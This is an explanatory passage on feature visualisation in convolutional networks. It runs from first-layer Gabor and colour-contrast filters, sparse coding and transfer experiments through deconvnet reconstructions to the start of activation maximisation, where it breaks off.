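# Feature visualisation and interpretable units in convolutional networks, from Gabor filters to object detectors

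## Units, layers and the idea of a feature hierarchy

A convolutional neural network takes in an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes new grids from the previous layer's output. Networks trained to label photographs end with one score for each possible label. Inside such networks, researchers have found units with recognisable functions, including edge filters in the first layer, curve detectors a few layers later, and detectors for dog heads, lamps or faces near the output. Feature visualisation, one of the main tools for this work, uses optimisation to make an image that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible.

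The usual explanation for the sequence from edges to objects is that each layer builds its features from those in the layer before. This idea, the feature hierarchy, began as a hypothesis about cat brains, and engineers later built it into artificial networks. We therefore need to distinguish how much of the hierarchy researchers have found in trained networks from how much the designers assumed.

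### What a layer computes

Convolution slides a small grid of numbers, called a filter, over an image. At each position, it multiplies each number in the filter, called a weight, by the pixel under it and adds up the products. For example, a grey image four pixels high and six wide might have 0 0 1 1 0 0 in every row, which forms a bright vertical bar on a dark background, and a 3×3 filter might have −1 0 1 in every row. With the filter over the top left corner of the image, each of its rows contributes 1, so the sum is 3. Moving the filter across and down the image one pixel at a time produces a grid of two identical rows, 3 3 −3 −3. The values are positive where the image brightens from left to right and negative where it darkens.

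Two more steps usually follow. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, so only the response to the dark-to-bright edge remains. Max pooling then keeps the largest number in each 2×2 block. The right-hand column of the table repeats the calculation with the bar one pixel further left.

| Step | Original bar | Bar moved left |
|---|---|---|
| Image row | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 0 |
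| Convolution | 3 3 −3 −3 | 3 −3 −3 0 |
| ReLU | 3 3 0 0 | 3 0 0 0 |
| Max pooling | 3 0 | 3 0 |

The pooled output is the same in both cases. Pooling gives a network tolerance to some small shifts, but not to all of them. Moving the bar one pixel to the right instead changes the pooled row to 3 3.

The stride is the size of the step between one filter position and the next. The convolution above had a stride of 1 and the pooling a stride of 2. With a stride of 2, the filter would have produced only two numbers, 3 and −3.

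A colour photograph has three grids, or channels, for red, green and blue, and a 3×3 filter then needs 27 weights, nine for each. A layer holds many filters, and each one produces its own output channel. The filters of the next layer read all of those channels at once. In symbols, channel *k* of a layer has at position (*i*, *j*) the value

$$y_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c}\sum_{u,v} w_{k,c}(u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big)$$

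where $x_c$ is channel *c* of the layer before, $w_{k,c}$ holds the weights that connect the two channels, and $b_k$ is a constant. The ReLU (the "max" in the formula) is what makes depth worth having. Without it, two convolutions in a row would amount to one larger convolution.

Researchers who study single features use "unit" or "neuron" to mean a whole channel, which is one filter applied at every position. The filter's weights are the same everywhere because, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain in their review *Deep learning*, a pattern that can appear in one part of an image can appear in any other. Training sets the weights without anyone specifying that a unit should detect edges or any other feature. Over a very large number of images, it compares the network's scores with the correct labels, works out for each weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the error,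 and adjusts the weight to reduce the error.

### The networks and the photographs

Most of the evidence about units comes from four families of networks and two collections of photographs.

- ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs from the web; the version that networks usually train on has about a million images in 1,000 classes.
- Places is a collection labelled by type of scene, such as kitchen or beach, and its Places365 version has 365 scene types.
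- AlexNet, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, almost halved the error rate of the best competing methods in the 2012 ImageNet competition.
- VGG, which Simonyan and Zisserman described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), stacks small 3×3 filters in networks of 11 to 19 weight layers.
- InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is the 22-layer network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*.
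- ResNet, from 2015, has skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output.

InceptionV1 won the 2014 ImageNet competition and VGG came second, according to *A Non-Technical Survey on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2018). InceptionV1 is named after its modules, which run filters of several sizes side by side and stack the results as channels of one layer. From input to output, its layers are named conv2d0 to conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b. The network is small, with 7 million weights against 60 million for AlexNet and 138 million for VGG, according to the survey *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018). In 2020 the online journal Distill began a series of articles on InceptionV1, the Circuits thread, partly because the network has only around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to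 study one by one.

### How much of the image a unit can see

A unit in the first layer can respond only to the few pixels under its filter. A unit in the second layer reads a patch of first-layer outputs, each of which depends on its own patch of pixels, so the second-layer unit depends on a wider area. That area is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width for a plain stack of *L* layers:

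$$r = 1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big((k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i\Big)$$

Here $k_l$ is the filter width in layer *l* and $s_i$ is the stride of layer *i*. Two 3×3 layers with stride 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so a unit in the second layer has a 5×5-pixel receptive field, and a third such layer increases the field to 7×7. If a 2×2 pooling step with stride 2 sits between two 3×3 layers, the field is 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8 pixels wide, because each step after the pooling covers twice the distance in the image.

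Simonyan and Zisserman used this arithmetic to argue for small filters. Three 3×3 layers cover the same 7×7 patch as a single 7×7 layer, but they need 27 weights for each pair of channels instead of 49 and apply a ReLU three times instead of once.

Receptive fields are large by the last convolutional features. Araujo and colleagues calculate 195 pixels for AlexNet, 212 for the 16-layer VGG, and 483 for a 50-layer ResNet. In the later networks, the receptive field usually covers the whole image.

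These widths are upper limits. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured the influence of each pixel in the field as the derivative of the unit's output with respect to that pixel. A central pixel can reach the output by many more paths than a corner pixel can. In two stacked 3×3 layers whose weights all equal one, the path counts across the field are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 in each direction, so the central pixel has nine paths and each corner has one. As more layers are added, this profile approaches a bell curve. For *n* such layers with *k*×*k* filters, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{n(k^2-1)/12}$, while the full width of the field grows in proportion to *n*. Twenty layers of 3×3 filters therefore have a receptive field 41 pixels wide, but the standard deviation of the influence is under 4 pixels.

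The derivation assumes a linear network with uniform or random weights. In simulations with untrained networks, Luo and colleagues found that the effective field grew roughly as predicted, though a ReLU made its shape somewhat less regular. They also observed that the effective field can start small and widen during training. The theoretical field of a late unit may therefore span the whole photograph while the unit depends mostly on a patch near the middle, so a receptive field large enough to contain a dog is not evidence that the unit responds to the whole dog.

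### Where the hierarchy comes from

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while shining spots and slits of light on the retina. They used twenty-four cats and studied forty-five cells thoroughly, for two to nine hours each. In most cells they could map excitatory regions, where light raised the firing rate, and neighbouring inhibitory regions, where light suppressed it. One cell responded weakly to a small spot at the centre of its field and not at all to a large spot that covered the whole field. A narrow vertical slit drove it strongly, but the same slit laid horizontally had no effect. This is because the vertical slit fills the excitatory strip and misses the inhibitory flanks, whereas the horizontal one crosses both and the effects cancel. A filter with positive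 and negative weights sums its inputs in much the same way.

Three years later Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, classified 303 cells, 233 as simple and 70 as complex. Simple cells had separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, from which one could predict their responses to other shapes. Complex cells also required a bar or edge at a particular angle, but they responded to it across a much wider area, and a map made with small spots did not predict their behaviour.

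To explain the complex cells, Hubel and Wiesel proposed that several simple cells with the same preferred angle, and with fields staggered across a small area, all excite one complex cell. An edge at that angle sets off at least one of the simple cells wherever it falls in the area, so the complex cell fires too. They based this scheme on the match between the two kinds of field and on the anatomy, since cells with the same preferred angle lie together in columns. They did not trace a connection from an identified simple cell to an identified complex one, and they called the scheme "obviously tentative". They also remarked that complex cells are in one sense less selective than the cells that supposedly feed them, because position matters less. A hierarchy of this kind therefore needs an operation that makes responses more tolerant as well as one that makes them more specific.

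The neocognitron, a network that Fukushima (1980) simulated on a computer, alternates layers of S-cells, modelled on simple cells, with layers of C-cells, modelled on complex cells. An S-cell responds to a particular arrangement of features, and all S-cells in one sheet share the same weights, as in convolution. A C-cell responds if at least one S-cell in a small neighbourhood does, which is close to pooling. Fukushima illustrates this with the letter A. S-cells in the first stage respond to the peak at the top and to the two places where the crossbar meets the legs. An S-cell in the second stage responds only if all three features are present in roughly the right positions, and stray line endings inhibit it.

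Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4, twenty times each, at random positions and without labels. Afterwards, each digit activated exactly one cell in the last layer, wherever it appeared, and that cell responded to no other digit. With ten digits, the result was sensitive to the network's settings. Fukushima knew that some complex cells receive input directly from the relay station before the cortex, which contradicts the original 1962 scheme, but he kept the hierarchy as a description of the main flow of information. Although he designed the stages himself, the neocognitron shows that a machine built in stages can recognise shapes.

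The review by LeCun and colleagues gives the standard account of the feature hierarchy. The first layer of a trained network typically represents edges at particular angles and places, the second detects motifs (arrangements of edges), the third "may assemble motifs into larger combinations" that match parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. They argue that the visible world is built this way, so a learning procedure that can exploit the structure will do so. This is a reasonable argument about what networks ought to learn, but the review offers no unit-by-unit measurements of the middle layers.

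In *Zoom In*, the opening essay of the Circuits thread, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a field divided between researchers who treat meaningful units as almost trivial and others who hold that networks mainly detect texture and local structure. They suggest that the problem is partly that researchers lack words to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector whose output happens to correlate with the object's presence.

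### Four claims about a unit

People who call a unit "a dog detector" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

1. The unit responds to dogs. Its output is reliably higher when a dog is in its receptive field.
2. The unit responds only to dogs. This is much harder to establish, because it concerns every image that nobody has tried, and some units, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things.
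3. The network uses the unit to recognise dogs. A unit could respond to dogs and have almost no influence on the final score for any breed.
4. The unit is built from simpler features in the way the hierarchy describes, for instance from eyes, snout and fur in the right arrangement. A unit that added up patches of fur, wherever they lay, could pass all the earlier tests on ordinary photographs and fail this one.

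Hubel and Wiesel had good evidence that a complex cell responds to edges at a certain angle. But they found the best stimuli by trial and error, which they warned could lead them to over- or underestimate how complicated those stimuli are, so they could not rule out other triggers. They inferred the wiring and could only speculate about how the cat uses the cell. A unit's responses, wiring and use are all far easier to study in an artificial network, because the experimenter can read every weight, present any image and switch off any unit.

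The evidence comes in five main kinds:

- Weights show which earlier units excite or inhibit a unit, and at which positions, and so bear directly on how it is built.
- Dataset examples are natural images that drive the unit to a given level, and a wide sample of them can expose a second, unrelated trigger.
- Synthetic stimuli are images drawn to order, such as curves of known angle and radius, which let the experimenter vary one property and hold the rest fixed.
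- Visualisation starts from the unit and optimises an image to excite it, so that whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the response.
- Ablation silences the unit and measures what the network can no longer do, which makes it the most direct test of use.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that a family of units in InceptionV1 detects curves. Four concern the units' responses: visualisation, dataset examples, synthetic curves, and a test in which they rotated an image and found that as one unit stopped firing, the unit tuned to the next angle started. The other three concern wiring: the weights leading into the units, the later units that draw on them, and a version of the detector with every weight set by hand. None of the seven uses ablation, so the evidence that later units use the curve detectors comes from reading the connections. Olah and colleagues concluded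 that curves cause these units to fire and that any other trigger must be rare or weak, but they did not claim to have ruled out other triggers.

The work each method takes depends on the depth of the layer. Synthetic curves are easy to draw, but showing a synthetic dog from every side requires a three-dimensional model. Weights are easiest to read in the first layer, where each one multiplies the brightness of a pixel in one colour channel, so a whole filter can be printed as a small picture.

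## Gabor filters and colour contrast in the first layer

The first layer of a convolutional network trained on photographs almost always develops two kinds of filter. Some detect edges or stripes at one angle and closely match a formula called the Gabor function. Others detect colour, often a change from one colour to another. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) remark that researchers suspect badly chosen training settings or a software bug when a first layer lacks such filters. Theorists had arrived at the Gabor shape well before anyone trained a deep network on photographs, which raises the question of whether theory could predict the later layers too.

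### The Gabor function

A Gabor function is a wave that fades out with distance from a centre. It multiplies a sinusoid by a Gaussian, or bell curve:

$$g(x,y)=\exp\Big(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\varphi\Big)$$

Here $x'=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta$ and $y'=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta$ are the pixel coordinates after a rotation by θ. The parameters work as follows:

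- θ sets the angle. The wave runs along x′, so the stripes lie at right angles to that direction.
- λ is the wavelength in pixels, the combined width of one light and one dark stripe.
- φ is the phase, which slides the wave along under the bell curve. A phase of 0 puts a bright stripe at the centre with dark stripes beside it, which suits lines. A phase of −90° puts a change from dark to bright at the centre, which suits edges.
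- σ sets the size of the bell curve, and γ its shape. With γ below 1, the stripes become longer.

A small example has θ = 0, λ = 4, φ = −90°, γ = 1 and σ of about 0.85, so that the bell curve falls to half its height one pixel from the centre. On a 3×3 grid, after multiplication by four, the weights are −1 0 1 in the top row, −2 0 2 in the middle row and −1 0 1 in the bottom row. This is the Sobel filter, an edge detector that programmers have used since the 1960s. The table gives the filter's response to four small patches, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright.

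| Patch | Rows of the patch | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge, bright on the right | 0 1 1 / 0 1 1 / 0 1 1 | 4 |
| Diagonal edge | 0 0 1 / 0 1 1 / 1 1 1 | 3 |
| Horizontal edge | 0 0 0 / 1 1 1 / 1 1 1 | 0 |
| Vertical edge, bright on the left | 1 1 0 / 1 1 0 / 1 1 0 | −4 |

The horizontal edge gives zero because each row of the patch is uniform and each row of the filter sums to zero. The diagonal edge still gives three quarters of the full response, so a filter this small is not very selective for angle. A larger filter with longer stripes would be more selective. The ReLU turns the −4 into zero, so a network needs a second filter with the signs reversed to detect that edge.

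### Why the weights are a picture

First-layer weights multiply pixel values, so a filter printed as a picture, with mid-grey for zero, also shows the stimulus it responds to most strongly. The response is a sum of products, w·x, and among all patches x with the same total contrast, this sum is largest when x is proportional to w. In a later layer, each weight multiplies the output of another unit, so a grid of weights is hard to interpret without knowing what that unit detects. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that researchers have studied the first layer far more than other layers because it is so easy to look at.

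### The same shape from theory

Dennis Gabor introduced the one-dimensional Gabor function in 1946 in a theory of communication. A signal cannot have both a precise position in time and a precise frequency, and Gabor's function gives the best possible compromise between the two. In 1980 Marčelja proposed that it describes Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, and Daugman extended the analysis to two dimensions. Jones and Palmer (1987) fitted two-dimensional Gabor functions to the receptive fields of simple cells and concluded that the function describes most of their spatial properties reasonably accurately. Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields in Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, found the same in monkeys.

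A good fit does not explain why cells have this shape. Daugman argued that Gabor functions cover position and frequency efficiently, but Field (1987) objected that this does not make them an efficient code for every image. Efficiency depends on the statistics of the images, and a Gabor code would be poor for many conceivable kinds of image.

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether natural images themselves lead to the shape. They assumed that a patch of an image, I, is approximately a sum of patterns $\psi_i$, each multiplied by a coefficient $a_i$ that changes from patch to patch. Neither the patterns nor the coefficients are given in advance. A learning procedure looks for the ones that minimise

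$$E=\sum_{x,y}\Big(I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\psi_i(x,y)\Big)^2+\mu\sum_i\log\Big(1+\frac{a_i^2}{s^2}\Big)$$

where μ and s are constants. The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch. The second is a penalty that is lower for sparse codes, in which most coefficients are close to zero. With s = 1, two coefficients of 1 cost 2 log 2, or about 1.39, while a single coefficient of √2 carries the same total energy and costs only log 3, about 1.10.

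The procedure alternates between finding the best coefficients for each patch with the patterns fixed and adjusting the patterns slightly to reduce the average cost over many patches. Olshausen and Field used 192 patterns, starting from random values, and patches of 16×16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American northwest. They first filtered the photographs to even out the strength of coarse and fine detail. After about 400,000 presentations, the great majority of the patterns were small striped patches, each with its own position, angle and stripe width. These resembled the receptive fields of simple cells, but their ratio of length to width averaged 1.3, against about 2 for simple cells, and they covered a range of spatial frequencies averaging 1.1 octaves, against about 1.5.

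Two comparisons show how much of this result comes from the images. Principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated patterns that capture as much of the variance as possible, produced waves that spread across the whole patch. It uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, and it gave identical-looking patterns for noise with the same mix of frequencies as natural scenes but no edges. Olshausen and Field also ran their sparse coding procedure on artificial images. It learned single pixels from images built from a few isolated bright pixels, and gratings from images built from a few gratings. Sparse coding therefore recovers the sparse parts of the images it is given, and it produces Gabor functions from natural scenes because those parts include short pieces of edge.

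Sparse autoencoders, which researchers now apply to the inner layers of networks, also aim to reconstruct their input accurately from a sparse code. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) extended the original work to codes with more patterns than input dimensions, and most sparse autoencoders use codes of this kind.

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, obtained similar filters by seeking statistical independence instead of sparsity. Their method, independent component analysis, multiplies each patch x by a matrix W, whose rows are the filters, and adjusts W to make the outputs as independent of one another as possible. Many matrices can make the outputs uncorrelated. One solution consists of the waves of principal component analysis, and another of identical tiny spots, each with an opposite surround, that pick out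 single pixels. Independence is a much stronger requirement because it also rules out relationships that correlation misses. From 17,595 patches of 12×12 pixels, taken from four natural scenes, Bell and Sejnowski obtained 144 filters. Most were local and had a preferred angle, though a few were small checkerboards and one measured overall brightness. Their outputs were also sparser than those of the other two solutions, which helps to explain why seeking independence and seeking sparsity produce similar filters.

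Their work also shows a limit to reading filters as pictures. In their results, the filter that detects a component looks different from the pattern that the component contributes to the image. A printed filter shows how a unit computes its response, and it need not look like the part of the scene that the unit detects.

### What trained networks learn

Both of these methods used grey images without labels, whereas AlexNet learned from labelled colour photographs. Its training objective had no term that encouraged sparse or independent outputs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) shows all 96 filters in the network's first layer, each 11×11 pixels with three colour channels. The filters are edges and stripes at many angles and widths, and coloured blobs.

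The network was too large for one graphics processor of the time, so Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of the filters on each of two processors. Second-layer filters received input only from the 48 first-layer channels on their own processor, while third-layer filters received input from both processors. The 48 first-layer filters on one processor became largely insensitive to colour, while those on the other became largely specific to colour. This happened in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, although the two processors could swap roles. Krizhevsky and colleagues attribute the division to the restricted connections. Image statistics may explain why both kinds of filter appear, but they would not have been enough to predict such a clean separation between the processors.

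A two-pixel filter can illustrate how colour contrast works. Its weights for red, green and blue are 1, 1, −2 on the left pixel and −1, −1, 2 on the right. Yellow is red plus green, so a yellow pixel to the left of a blue one gives 2 + 2 = 4, and the reverse order gives −4. An edge between two greys gives 0, however strong it is, because grey has equal amounts of the three colours and the weights at each pixel sum to zero. Conversely, a Gabor filter with the same weights in all three channels does not respond to a colour change that leaves the sum of red, green and blue the same.

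Colour-contrast filters in one layer vary in both hue and angle, and Olah and colleagues note that these two properties interact. Rotating a yellow-blue filter by 180° has the same effect as swapping its colours, so a full set needs every angle but only half of the colour wheel.

Most of the first-layer filters in InceptionV1 are recognisably Gabor-like or colour-contrast filters, but they are irregular. A later version of the network, from the TF-Slim software library, has much cleaner ones. Olah and colleagues think this is probably due to batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's values over a batch of training images to a standard average and spread. They suggest that this gives the early layers a clearer signal about how to change their weights. Their explanation isn't based on a controlled comparison, but it fits the remark by Yosinski and colleagues that an unusual first layer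 points to a problem in training.

*Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) describes networks whose early-layer filters must follow the Gabor formula, so training can adjust only the formula's parameters. On several datasets these networks came close to the accuracy of standard ones and sometimes exceeded it, which suggests that accuracy depends very little on anything in freely trained filters beyond the Gabor shape.

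Basic vision transformers have no convolutional layers, but their input step amounts to a convolution. It cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and multiplies each patch by the same learned matrix. For patches of that size, this is the same as applying 16×16 filters with a stride of 16. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the vision transformer in 2020, published pictures of the principal components of these filters, which look like smooth waves and colour gradients across the patch. The pictures suggest that transformers also begin by measuring stripes and colour differences. They don't show whether single filters resemble Gabor functions, because the principal components of many small filters at different positions would also be waves that cover the whole patch.

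### Do the filters transfer to other tasks?

If first-layer filters reflect natural images in general, they should be useful for tasks other than the one the network learned. Yosinski and colleagues used this idea to measure how general each layer is. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into halves A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network much like AlexNet on each half. They then copied the first *n* layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new later layers on B. If the new network performs as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied features are general, at least with respect to B.

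Accuracy could also fall for a reason unrelated to A. To check this, they copied the first *n* layers of the B network, froze them, and retrained the rest on B. Accuracy still fell when they cut the network in the middle, most at layers four and five. Neighbouring layers had evidently adapted to each other during training in ways that the new layers could not relearn alone.

A network trained from scratch on 500 classes reached 62.5% accuracy. Layers one and two transferred from A to B with almost no loss, layer three lost a little, and layers four to seven lost more. Comparison with the control showed that the loss at layers three to five came mainly from separating layers that had adapted to each other, while the loss at layers six and seven came mainly from features that were too specific to A.

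Random halves of ImageNet resemble each other because, for example, each contains several kinds of cat. Yosinski and colleagues therefore made a second split, into 551 classes of mostly man-made things and 449 of natural ones. With seven layers copied, accuracy dropped by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random split. Features transferred between the man-made and natural classes still worked better than random filters. Freezing random weights in the first one or two layers reduced accuracy sharply, and with three or more the network performed near chance. In at least one of those cases training did not converge, so better settings might have helped.

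This experiment became the standard evidence that features go from general to specific with depth. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues challenged that conclusion in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (first posted in 2024), using networks with depthwise separable convolution. This replaces each ordinary convolution with depthwise filters that process each channel separately, followed by pointwise weights that mix the channels at each position. For 100 input and 100 output channels and 7×7 filters, this needs 14,900 weights instead of 490,000.

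Babaiee and colleagues repeated the man-made and natural split with ConvNeXt, a network of this type. They copied the depthwise filters from the man-made network, froze them, and trained everything else on the natural classes. Accuracy was 86.9%, the same as without copying. It fell only to 86.2% when they shuffled the filters across layers, and stayed at 86.9% when they reused the filters of the first three layers throughout the network. Filters learned from photographs of food even helped a network classify breeds of cat and dog. Its accuracy was 9.5 percentage points higher than with frozen filters learned from the pet photographs themselves, of which there were far fewer.

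They also tested ResNet-50, which uses ordinary convolutions. It kept 92.5% of its original accuracy after they copied all 49 convolutional layers from the man-made network. Smaller ResNets kept considerably less, closer to the 2014 result. This test challenges Yosinski and colleagues more directly because it moved whole layers from one task to the other, and it suggests that the size of the drop depends a good deal on the network.

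Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) followed up with *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, which reduced the depthwise filters to eight. They compressed the trained filters into a one-dimensional code, drew 50 samples from it, and discarded samples one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least harm. After refining the search, they replaced every filter in a trained network with the nearest of the eight, allowing only a change of scale and a constant offset. The largest ConvNeXt model has 49,632 depthwise filters, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.8% without retraining. Using eight random filters instead gave 0.09%. A smaller model, trained from the start with the eight filters frozen, reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5% for ordinary training.

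Four of the eight filters take differences between nearby positions, two are smooth edge detectors, one compares a centre with its surroundings, and one blurs slightly. The two edge detectors are close to derivatives of a Gaussian, which look much like a Gabor function with one dark and one light stripe. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"* (2025) replaced all eight with filters defined by mathematical formulas and reported almost the same accuracy as with the learned ones.

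### How far the prediction reaches

Later layers are harder to predict than the first. The tests with artificial images show that sparse coding returns whatever sparse parts its input contains, so predicting what a layer will learn requires knowing the statistics of its input. For the first layer, those are the statistics of photographs. One could apply sparse coding to the first layer's outputs to derive the second, and continue upwards, but the input statistics at each step would also depend on what all the earlier layers had learned. Olshausen and Field listed the more complex responses at later stages of the visual system as unexplained, and left open whether further statistical structure in natural images could account for them.

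The features a network learns also depend on its labels. In the random split of ImageNet, both halves came from the same pool of photographs, yet features from layers six and seven were partly specific to the classes in their own half. The final layer has one output for each class, so the list of labels predicts what its units respond to better than any theory of natural images.

The master key filters are the best evidence for predictability in deep layers, but they account for only part of what a layer computes. In every ConvNeXt experiment with frozen depthwise filters, training still set the pointwise weights, which determine the channels that a unit combines. A filter that detects edges when applied to brightness will detect the borders of furry regions when applied to a channel that responds to fur, so deep features can be specific even if the filters are general. When Babaiee and colleagues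 froze the pointwise weights instead, accuracy on the food photographs fell from 87.6% to 63.6%, even though the weights came from a network trained on those same photographs. They suspect that this was another case of layers having adapted to each other, so the experiment does not show whether pointwise weights are general or specific. In the networks with eight fixed filters, nearly all learning takes place in these weights, and no theory of natural images has yet predicted what they will combine.

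## Making pictures of what a unit responds to

Beyond the first layer, displaying a unit's weights as an image no longer shows what the unit detects. Researchers can instead take a photograph that activates the unit and trace the response back to the pixels, or start from noise and adjust the pixels until the unit responds strongly. The resulting image depends on the method as well as the unit, and most later work on these pictures tries to separate the two influences.

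### Tracing a response back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained an eight-layer network much like AlexNet on ImageNet and attached a reversed copy of each layer to it. They called the reversed copy a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. It has no weights of its own and learns nothing. To explain one response, they proceeded as follows:

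1. Run a photograph through the network and record which position in each pooling block held the largest value. These records are the "switches".
2. In the layer of interest, keep the response in question and set all others to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at its recorded position and fill the rest of the block with zeros.
4. Rectify: replace negative values with zero, because the original layer's outputs were never negative either.
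5. Filter: apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value back over the inputs that contributed to it.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each earlier layer until the signal reaches the pixels.

For example, if a pooling block has 1 7 in its top row and 2 3 in its bottom row, the switch points to the top right. A returning signal of 5 then becomes 0 5 in the top row and 0 0 in the bottom row. If the filter below has the weights −1 0 1, the filtering step turns that 5 into −5 0 5, a small picture of a dark-to-bright edge.

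Zeiler and Fergus did this for the nine strongest responses of randomly chosen units, using photographs not used in training, and printed each reconstruction beside the original patch. Units in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 had units for textures such as mesh, and for text. Layer 4 units were more class-specific, responding for example to dog faces or birds' legs, and layer 5 had units for whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. The nine patches for one layer-5 unit seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions highlighted the grass in the background.

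This became one of the best-known pictures of the feature hierarchy. It is evidence about what units respond to at each depth, but it does not show that the network builds the dog face in layer 4 from the textures in layer 3, because Zeiler and Fergus did not examine which layer-3 units feed which layer-4 units.

Zeiler and Fergus tested whether the network responds similarly to the same part of different objects. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, covered the same part of the face in each, and checked which features in a layer rose and which fell. A lower score means the changes were more consistent from dog to dog. In layer 5 the scores were 0.067 and 0.069 for the two eyes and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random areas. In layer 7 the difference was much smaller, with scores of 0.068 to 0.069 for the eyes and nose and 0.073 for random areas. Zeiler and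 Fergus suggest that the last layers may distinguish between breeds.

### The occlusion test

A convincing reconstruction might not show what actually caused a unit's response, so Zeiler and Fergus checked some directly. They slid a grey square across a photograph and, at each position, recorded the response of the strongest layer-5 unit and the probability of the correct label. The unit's response fell sharply when the square covered the region shown in the reconstruction.

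In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face reduced the probability of "Pomeranian", and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the most active layer-5 unit responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the label depended most on the wheel. In a photograph of people and a dog, the most active unit responded to the human faces, but the label depended on the dog. These are only three photographs, but they show that the most active unit need not be the one that matters most for the label.

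The pictures also exposed faults in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, and reconstructions from its second layer contained aliasing, false patterns caused by sampling too coarsely. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters from 11×11 to 7×7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. Their network had a top-5 error of 16.5% on the validation photographs, compared with the 18.2% reported by Krizhevsky and colleagues. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five highest-scoring labels. Averaging five of the new networks gave 15.3% on the test set, compared with 16.4% for five AlexNets. The new model also dropped AlexNet's division of the middle layers between two processors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of filter size and stride.

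### How much of the picture comes from the unit?

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that the deconvnet computes almost the same thing as a gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel affects the unit's response. The two calculations differ only at the ReLUs, where the gradient calculation blocks a backward signal if the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass, whereas the deconvnet blocks it if the signal itself is negative. For example, if two ReLUs had inputs of 2 and −1 and receive backward signals of −3 and 4, the gradient calculation passes on −3 and 0, and the deconvnet passes on 0 and 4.

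This small change makes the pictures much sharper but harder to interpret. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, kept the switches from one photograph fixed and varied the unit at which the backward pass began. In deep layers the picture hardly changed when they replaced the most active unit with a random one, or even with a random mixture of all the units. Most of its structure came from the switches, which record where things were in the photograph. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) also describes a dependence on pooling, as the deconvnet failed to give sharp, recognisable pictures for the higher layers of a network without max pooling.

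The nine photographs are still informative, since Zeiler and Fergus chose them because they activated the unit. The reconstructions add less than they seem to, which weakens interpretations based on them, such as that of the grass unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi got less sharp pictures than the 2013 ones using standard versions of AlexNet and VGG, so some of the difference may come from the network. They point out that optimising an image from noise avoids the problem, because the switches change with the image instead of being set in advance by a photograph.

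### Optimising the input

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced this method as activation maximisation. With the network's weights fixed, they looked for the input

$$x^*=\arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho}h(x)$$

where *h*(*x*) is the unit's response and ρ fixes the length of *x*, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without this limit, turning up the contrast could raise the response forever. The search uses gradient ascent. It starts from random pixels, moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the response, rescales the image to length ρ, and repeats until the response stops rising.

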